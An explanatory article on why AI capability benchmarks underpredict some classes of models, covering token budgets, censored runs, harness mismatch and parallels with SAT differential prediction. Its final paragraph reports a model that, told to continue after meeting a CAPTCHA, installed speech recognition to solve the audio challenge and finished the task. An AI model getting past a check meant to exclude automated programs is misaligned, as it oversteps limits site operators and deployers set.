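# Correcting AI Capability Tests That Underpredict Some Classes of Models

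## How a capability score becomes a prediction about deployment

A capability test consists of a set of tasks, along with the software and rules under which an AI model attempts them, and produces a score for how well the model did. Most public capability tests are called benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens them to standardized tests. As with those tests, few people care about the score itself. A company that buys a coding model wants to know how much work the model will get done. A government institute that tests a model's hacking skills wants to know what criminals could do with it. Both use the score to predict what will happen in deployment, when people use the model outside the test.

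Predictions of deployment performance based on capability scores can be systematically too low for some classes of models. A model class is any group of models that an analysis treats alike, such as one developer's family, one generation, or the reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. The usual suspected causes are a token limit that stops some models early, agent software that suits other models better, and an answer format that some models handle badly. Educational and employment testers have worked on the same problem for about sixty years, with mixed success.

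### One task from prompt to score

The research group Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a benchmark called MirrorCode in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The model receives the documentation and some example test inputs, and it can run the original program any number of times to see its output. It has no internet access, and it chooses how to structure the new program.

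A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software that turns this text into action, gives the model its tools, manages what it can see and determines when it stops. Epoch AI's harness is simple. The model writes a command, the harness executes it inside a sealed container and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The model's tools are a command line, a file editor, a function that checks the code against the visible tests, and another that submits the finished work. When the record of the session outgrows what the model can read at once, the harness condenses it.

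Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word, and each session has a token budget, the number of tokens a model may use on one task before the test stops it. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each task. It then copies the submitted code to a separate machine without the original program and runs hundreds or thousands of test cases, on average about a third of which the model never saw. A task counts as solved only if the output matches the original program's exactly in every test, and the model's score is its average rate of complete solves.

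According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251, a job that would take a human engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing only an unusual case in a little-used command for date annotations. Under the all-or-nothing rule that counts as a failure, though Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect and most users would probably agree. Spending limits matter as much as the pass rule. Many software benchmarks allow only around $1 to $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped the $251 run after 4 percent of the spending, giving an equally capable model a score of zero.

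Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques: prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to tools, improving its harness, picking the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of the model criticize each other's work. Developers also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on the relevant kind of task. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model's elicitation gap is the difference between its test score and the score it would reach with better elicitation.

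### Predictor, criterion and underprediction

Testing specialists call a score used for prediction the predictor and the later outcome the criterion. For a coding model, the predictor might be a MirrorCode score and the criterion the share of real jobs that the model completes for customers. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) asks the standard psychometric question of whether the score predicts performance in real deployment, and points out that people already use such scores to justify deployment decisions, safety certifications and compliance claims. There is often little evidence that the scores predict that performance. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that commonly used static benchmarks have validity problems just as the need to anticipate real-world performance grows.

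Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) suggests that policymakers ask what someone claims about a system, what the test covered, and what evidence connects the two. For gotree, the claim might be that a model can take on software projects that last weeks. The test covered projects with an exact specification and a working original to check against, which few customers can supply. Epoch AI also warns that models have probably seen the original code in training, although it expects the measured ability to carry over to unfamiliar programs. Both points would make the score too high as a prediction, but a test that overrates all models can still underrate one class relative to the others.

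Suppose an evaluator has test scores and deployment records for 40 models and fits one regression line, the common line, through all of them. The line predicts that a model that scores 50 will complete 40 percent of its users' jobs. Ten of the 40 models belong to one class, and the models in that class that score 50 complete 55 percent. If models across the class exceed their predictions by the same 15 percentage points, the common line underpredicts the class's performance.

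Underprediction arises when the elicitation gap is larger for one class of models than for another, for example when the test lowers one class's scores by 30 points and another's by 10. If the test lowers every model's score by 10 points, the line fitted to those scores shifts to compensate and the predictions stay the same. A low score alone is not enough either, since a class may score 20 and then perform exactly as a score of 20 predicts. Because the errors around an ordinary least-squares line average zero across all models, underprediction for one class means overprediction for the rest on average. In the example, the other 30 models must fall short of their predictions by an average of 5 points.

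### What a model can do and what it usually does

"Performance in deployment" can mean either the most a model can do with good elicitation or what it will typically do for its users, many of whom type a short request into a standard product and would balk at a $251 bill. Much confusion comes from switching between these two meanings.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have mostly written about the maximum a system can achieve. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". This definition rests on an older distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether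 she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Her failure does not show that she lacks this understanding. Prompt format, context length and output limits can make a language model fail in a similar way.

A test can only set a lower bound on a model's maximum performance. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes this point about token budgets. If a model's score is still rising when the evaluation stops, the reported score is a lower bound. For typical performance, a test can err in either direction. Testing with ten billion tokens at high reasoning effort is a reasonable way to look for the maximum, but it probably overpredicts what a casual user will get. A test capped at a few million tokens may come close to what a casual user gets but fall far short of what a well-funded team could get. Whether a score is too low therefore depends on whether it should predict maximum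 or typical performance, though this is an inference and not a result from these sources.

The two also get closer over time. As AISI notes, the price per token falls, and ordinary customers can later afford budgets that only a laboratory would pay for today.

### Ranking, thresholds and forecasts

The harm from an underprediction depends on how people use the score. When they use it to rank models, a shortfall that affects every model equally does little harm, but an unequal one can reverse the order, so that a buyer picks the worse model or a developer abandons the better design. Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. It recommends using a standard harness to compare models, since customizing the harness for each model makes direct comparison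 difficult, and using leading commercial products to assess the frontier. A standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may still suit some models better than others.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether rankings hold outside the test. It discusses a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The correlation between the public ranking and the ranking on a hidden evaluation was 0.69 across 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams on the execution track. The interval for the execution track ran from −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with a moderate relationship or with none. These figures show that a ranking can fail to transfer, but not that any class of models scored too low, because nobody broke the results down by class.

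A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. Whether a model crosses it depends on the model's absolute capability, not its rank among models, so even a shortfall common to all models is a problem unless the threshold allows for it. An underprediction can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with the safeguards of a harmless one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a company policy that promises prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tools in order to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers gave the policy half marks on this point because the company had not shown that its efforts would match those of the people it was worried about. That seems the right standard. Attackers differ in skill and money, so the relevant maximum is the capability that the attackers in question could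 get from the model.

Forecasters care about how fast capability is growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks time horizons, the length of task, measured in hours of human expert work, that a model completes with a given probability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI takes Claude Sonnet 4.5's result to mean that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the test. AISI keeps the token cap low so that results are comparable, and says that the cap understates what the models can do.

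The token cap cuts newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which makes the measured doubling time longer. If it cut every model's horizon by the same factor, the curve would be lower but the doubling time would not change. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. A government that plans its cyber defenses around the capped trend will overestimate how much time it has.

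### The parallel with admissions tests

Colleges have used scores as predictions for far longer. College Board's *Additional Information for Students* (2024) describes predicting how prepared students are for college as a primary purpose of the SAT, its admissions test. The predictor is the SAT score, and the criterion is usually the first-year grade average. Researchers have long compared the grades that groups of students earned with the grades predicted by a regression line common to all groups. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), a College Board study of its own test, did this for 223,858 students at 171 colleges. Women in the sample scored lower than men on average on both halves of the test (574 against 613 in mathematics) but earned better grades (3.11 against 2.91). The SAT underpredicted women's grades by 0.10 to 0.13 points,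 roughly an eighth to a sixth of a standard deviation. Studies usually find that it overpredicts grades for men and for Black and Hispanic students.

A test that underpredicts how a class of models will do in deployment poses the same kind of problem as one that underpredicts how a group of students will do in college. Applying the methods from student testing to models is an inference, but a useful one, because testers already know how easily a gap between predicted and actual performance misleads. Marini and colleagues list explanations for the gap that have little to do with the test, including courses with more lenient grading and unmeasured differences, and they consider the precise source hard to isolate. An evaluator who finds that a class of models does better in deployment than its scores predicted has the same doubt about the cause.

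The parallel with the SAT is weak in several ways, and one difference favors the AI evaluator. An applicant takes the SAT a few times at most and learns from each sitting, whereas an evaluator can rerun a model at will, and each fresh run has no memory of the last. The evaluator can also change the token budget or the harness and keep everything else fixed. An evaluator who suspects that the time limit is lowering scores can remove it, though a single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

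AI evaluators have smaller samples than researchers who study admissions tests. Marini and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 15 students at a college, and few developers' model families would meet that minimum. AISI's analysis of how many tokens cyber tasks require used 11 frontier models. Models from one developer also share data and training methods, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated students. College Board's *SAT Validity* lists a study that found the test's predictions stable from one cohort to the next, but a correction estimated on last year's AI models may be wrong for this year's. Performance can change even between versions of one model. AISI saw a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finish a simulated network attack that no model had finished before.

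A college that misjudges an applicant wrongs a person, and much of the argument over admissions tests is about fairness to groups of people. Nobody owes a model that kind of fairness. A model's score needs correcting because customers, governments and the public rely on the prediction, so evaluators can consider adjustments that would be objectionable if applied to people. But model testing also lacks a safeguard that admissions testing has. Applicants whom a test underrates have every reason to complain, while a developer whose model scores too low on a test of dangerous capabilities has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

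## Token budgets that stop newer models too early

The token budget is the easiest suspected cause of underprediction to study. An evaluator can run models with a very large budget, record how many tokens each successful run needed, and work out which successes a smaller budget would have missed. AISI has done this on a large scale, and its results suggest that the same cap can lower a new model's score much more than an old one's, though only on some kinds of task.

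### Why one cap costs newer models more

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for each of 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to solve it. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. These figures are only a rough guide, because they rise faster than in proportion to human time.

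A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The cap doesn't lower the score of a model that would have failed the long tasks anyway. Suppose a test has five short tasks that need 1 million tokens each and five long ones that need 10 million each. An old model can solve only the short tasks, and a new model can solve all ten. Under a cap of 2 million tokens per task, both score 50 percent, and the common line predicts the same deployment performance for both. If customers bring long tasks and pay for enough tokens, that prediction is too low for the new model.

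Newer models may also make better use of extra tokens on a task of a given length, by checking their work or trying another approach. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from the need for more tokens on larger tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular report that, until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed results because agents lost track of their work and could not recover from mistakes. When the two organizations ran older and newer models with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt, the newer models gained more. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

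However, newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task, which makes a fixed cap more generous to them. AISI's narrow cyber suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. By the rule of thumb, it should have needed far more tokens for tasks of that length. Evaluators have to measure whether a cap hurts newer models more on balance.

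### Seven benchmarks with the cap raised

The most thorough measurement so far is in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. The five main benchmarks were TerminalBench (work at a command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The researchers added earlier data on two cyber benchmarks, with ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and five models on The Last Ones. In all, the study covers twelve models.

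Every model ran five times on each task in each condition, using the same simple harness. The budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks, and reached 50 million and 100 million on the cyber benchmarks. When the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a second model judged the answers and ended the run if three or more in a row were essentially the same.

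In the no-feedback condition, the model received only a confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. In runs with oracle feedback, it was told whether each answer was correct, or how many points the answer had earned on HealthBench. These runs ended when the model gave a fully correct answer. The cyber data came only from runs with oracle feedback.

From these runs the researchers drew a cumulative success curve for each model, which gives its score at every budget up to the cap. For run *i*, let sᵢ be the final score and κᵢ the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

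S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the run reached its score within t tokens and 0 if it did not. Take five runs at one task, three of which succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens. The curve steps up to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at those points. A test with a cap of 1 million tokens would report 40 percent, and one with a cap of 5 million would report 60 percent.

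McFadyen and colleagues then compared each benchmark's usual published budget with their own. Where published budgets varied, they measured the gain from the highest one. The gains below are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions, with the spread after the ± sign. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Mean gain |
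|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is almost as large as the mean, so the models must have gained very different amounts. These differences matter more for underprediction than the average does. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks, each worth more than 8 points, and because the newer models' training data may have included some of these public problems.

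The tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro depends on where the comparison starts. The starting point of 16 million tokens corresponds to a limit of 250 turns, the highest in published use. The lowest published limit, 50 turns, is about half a million tokens. When AISI measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens instead, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent. An evaluator who uses a stricter limit therefore misses much more of a model's performance than the table suggests. Readers often cannot tell which limit an evaluator used, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

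On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's curve went flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. AISI also says the grading or the harness may have hidden some improvement.

### What newer models do with the extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

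Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks analyzed. The analysis excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task. A hacking task of average difficulty was an estimated 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach for the newest model than for the oldest. The difference was 63 points on FrontierMath and under 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, with the largest gain on the hacking tasks, where the estimates imply that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

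The evidence is more mixed on whether newer models gain more from each additional token. The researchers measured how steeply each curve rose once a model had begun to solve tasks, then correlated that steepness with release date. The rank correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.94 on the hacking tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on the other two. Outside the hacking tasks, these figures are based on six models, so few that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.60, positive or negative, about 14 percent of the time.

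*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, August 2026) supports the weaker claim that the largest token budget models can usefully spend has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. This growth is enough to make a fixed cap underestimate newer models by more each year. If two models' scores rise equally steeply with more tokens but the newer model's score keeps rising for longer, the cap cuts off more of the newer model's score.

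AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite. An evaluator who raised every new model's score by the average gain would therefore make predictions less accurate for users whose work resembles those tasks.

Splitting a token budget into many short attempts may also put the newest models at a disadvantage, even if the testing seems generous. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63 to 65 percent on FrontierMath. Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting on all five main benchmarks, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

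### How much of the gain a user would see

This study scored the models generously, giving a run full credit if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. A user without an answer key cannot pick out the right answer from a dozen. When the researchers rescored the no-feedback runs by the first or last answer alone, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then abandoned it. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

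Oracle feedback, which tells the model whether its answer was right, also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit again added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. The larger budget also added more with feedback (15.5 points) than without it (8.3 points). High-budget scores on exam-style questions therefore probably overstate what a user would get without such feedback.

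Other users do have something close to an oracle. A programmer can run the software's tests, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. The generous scoring seems fair for predicting the most these users could get from a model. It probably does not explain the newer models' lead, at least on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, where older models tended to gain more from repeated submissions.

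The study contains no records from deployment. It shows that elicitation gaps differ between generations, but not how many tokens users actually spend.

### Runs that the budget cut off

If a medical trial ends while a patient is still alive, the researcher knows only that the patient survived at least that long. Statisticians call this observation right-censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) treats AI agents' runs the same way. Let T be the number of steps an agent needs to succeed, and C the step at which the budget stops it. The evaluator sees whichever comes first. A stopped run shows only that T is greater than C, so the agent might have succeeded one step later or never.

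Counting a stopped run as a failure is correct for measuring whether the model can do the task within the budget, but not whether it can do the task at all. Discarding stopped runs also biases the result, because the remaining runs are disproportionately quick successes. Lotan and colleagues' method, from November 2026, instead continues a random selection of runs and gives them extra weight. If the evaluator continues one stopped run in four, each continued run counts four times. Lotan and colleagues use the weights to predict how many steps an agent will need. The same approach should work for estimating how much a cap lowers a capability score, though that is an inference.

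Evaluators have to choose which runs to continue at random, since continuing only the promising ones would overestimate the loss. For a similar reason, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run as censored only if something outside the agent stopped it, such as a fixed step limit, and not if the agent's own malformed output ended it. By that standard, the token budget censored few of McFadyen and colleagues' runs outside the cyber data. Without feedback, at least 92 percent of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On TerminalBench, a third ran out of tokens.

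AISI applies censoring when it estimates time horizons at different budgets. A success that took 10 million tokens counts at a budget of 50 million but not at 2.5 million. AISI then fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against human task time and uses it to find the 80 percent horizon. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens steepened the recent trend by about 60 percent and raised the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar jump on its set of cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

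The direction of the effect is well supported, but the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them, which is one reason it keeps the cap. METR has a similar problem with its software tasks. It checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

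Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks behave similarly, a sevenfold rise from 2 hours is a larger step than one from 3 minutes.

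Using the same long runs to estimate performance at several token budgets may exaggerate how much a small budget hurts performance. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, cautions that curves made this way show when the recorded runs succeeded. An agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens might plan differently. However, current agents are not always good at planning around a budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs hit a limit of 5 million tokens before the agent declared its work finished. After repeating those runs, the researchers attributed some of the weak results to poor budget tracking, but not most agents' shortfall.

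### When a budget is large enough

McFadyen and colleagues test for a plateau by asking how much the last doubling of the budget added. If y is the score in percentage points, the remaining growth at the cap is

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if g is below 1 point. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve passes the test if the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this measure all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on the hacking tasks at 50 million. On FrontierMath the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones mostly kept rising.

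The 0.3-point threshold is very small for samples of this size. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs each, it equals one or two successes out of 500. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, a single late success is enough to fail the test. A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off because it could get no further, while Mythos Preview leveled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

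AISI wants to use the plateau test to set a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve new tasks. That point will differ between benchmarks and will probably change with each generation of models. Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. An evaluator can set the budget where the cost is lowest. That budget is sensible for a buyer, but a test for dangerous capabilities needs a larger one, because the successes that matter may be rare and expensive.

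Sometimes a modest budget is enough. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that doubling one model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved its score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Evaluators also can't safely assume that a rising curve will continue in a straight line. AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same amount to success on its cyber tasks, but *When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) found that agents' gains per tenfold increase in tokens shrank at the largest budgets.

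Runs with small token budgets are still useful for some purposes. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation took five runs at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. They could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would be able to solve, and concluded that evaluators will have to keep raising budgets. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, so most of the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57 to 97 percent of the planned runs, and an evaluator could spend the savings on longer runs.

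## Harnesses and answer formats that suit some models better

An evaluator can raise a token budget by changing one number, but a harness involves dozens of choices, down to how it reports errors. Some of these choices lower every model's score about equally, and the common line accounts for that loss. Others lower scores only for models with certain habits, which can lead to underprediction if customers run those models in a different harness than the one used in the test.

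### Telling a bad harness from a bad match

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on practical work such as cleaning sales data and repairing software. Each task has three to seven parts, and a program checks the finished files and gives points for every part that is fully correct. A run that leaks sensitive data or tampers with protected files scores zero. In the main comparison, every model attempted each of 274 tasks once in every harness. Some of the mean scores, out of 100, are below.

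| Model | OpenCode | Goose | Nanobot | Mean of all seven harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 70.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.5 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.3 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 25.9 | 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Mean of all ten models | 67.4 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 65.0 |

Nanobot is a poor harness in general. Its average is almost 5 points below the overall mean, and six of the ten models got their lowest score in it. Goose's average is low too, but without Qwen3.8-27B it would be slightly above average.

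Yao and colleagues separate the two situations with an interaction residual. For model m in harness h, it is

I(m,h) = Q(m,h) − Q(m,·) − Q(·,h) + Q(·,·)

where Q(m,h) is the model's mean score in that harness, Q(m,·) is its average over all harnesses, Q(·,h) is the harness's average over all models, and Q(·,·) is the grand mean. The residual shows how far the score departs from what the model's general strength and the harness's general quality would predict. For Qwen3.8-27B in Goose, it is

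25.9 − 52.8 − 62.5 + 65.0 = −24.4

The same model's residual in Nanobot is −13.7, on top of the loss that Nanobot causes for models in general.

A residual depends on which models and harnesses are compared. GLM-5.3-Flash has a residual of +4.6 in Goose, but this fell to +1.9 when Yao and colleagues left out Qwen3.8-27B. Most of GLM-5.3-Flash's apparent good fit with Goose came from Qwen3.8-27B's collapse there, which had lowered the Goose average.

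If an evaluator had tested all ten models in Goose and customers had then used them in OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B would have scored 27 points below Gemma-4-31B in the test and 6 points above it in use. Any line that fit the other nine models would have badly underpredicted Qwen's performance in use. If customers had also used Goose, the low score would have been accurate.

Qwen3.8-27B's score varied by 39.2 points across the seven harnesses, while each of the other nine models varied by only 5.0 to 9.5 points. No run was repeated, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

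### Claude ahead in one harness and GPT in the others

The most striking reversal comes from October 2026. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four general-purpose harnesses on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own Codex, for a total of 66 configurations. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two models solved these numbers of tasks:

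| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

Claude would have seemed the better model to someone who tested only in OpenHands, but far worse than GPT to someone who tested only in PI. Each model attempted each task once, and treating the scores as independent samples gives a standard error of about 9 points for each lead. Claude's lead in OpenHands could therefore easily be chance. GPT's lead in PI and the 38-point swing between the two harnesses are each more than three standard errors, so it is fairly certain that PI suits GPT better than Claude on these tasks.

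Li and colleagues also warn that the settings did not match exactly. Every harness was set to high reasoning effort, but that setting may produce different amounts of thinking in different harnesses. Their results show that complete packages differ, but not which component causes the difference.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every task four times in *When Agents Fail* to reduce the effect of chance. On 45 software repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1 percent to 30.6 in Codex, but MiniMax won by 62.8 to 32.2 in OpenCode. Here too one of the leads is small, DeepSeek's in Codex, but MiniMax's 32-point gain from the change of harness is hard to attribute to chance.

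The same study calculated interaction residuals for the share of runs that ended normally with gradable output, whether or not it was correct. Two pairings, MiniMax with OpenCode and Kimi K2.7 with Pi, were 8 to 9 points above expectation, with 95 percent intervals that excluded zero. But residuals also changed sign between benchmarks. Kimi in Codex was 17.6 points below expectation on the software repairs and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts. Raising Kimi's LOCA-Bench result to offset its disadvantage on the software repairs would have increased the error.

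### Malformed calls, hung commands and early stops

Li and colleagues read pairs of transcripts in which the same model attempted the same task in two harnesses, to find out why a harness suits one model and not another. They examined 192 signs of failure, such as error messages and failed checks. In 180 of these cases, the model began responding to the problem without a prompt from the harness. Models could usually fix a mistake when they had evidence of it, so success depended heavily on whether the harness provided that evidence.

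Malformed tool calls are one example. Kimi K3 often left out a required field, the new content, when it called OpenHands' editor. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi was repeating that incomplete call. On one task, Kimi had finished designing the solution, but OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, so Kimi avoided the error there.

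Hung commands were a bigger problem in PI, whose command line has no default time limit. A command that never finishes blocks the run, and the model receives no further output. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided the problem by setting its own time limits on 56 to 67 percent of its commands. Kimi set no time limit on a task that involved moving text in an image, and its run stalled until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen it made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then diagnosed the fault and passed in 11 minutes.

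Harnesses also differ in what they do when a model stops too soon. If a response hits the output limit, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue. openJiuwen did this in 100 runs, and 48 of them went on to score above zero. Errors at the model's provider also caused some early stops. They cut off a response in 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on the command-line tasks, and the researchers scored those runs as failures, so Kimi's low score in PI is partly due to an unreliable connection rather than the model's habits.

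GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, in three harnesses, and asked the user to solve it each time. Two harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, sent a standard message telling the model to continue. The model then installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task, earning a full score. The two zeros may underrate the model, because in deployment a user might have been there to help. But the full score may reward behavior that the deploying company forbids.

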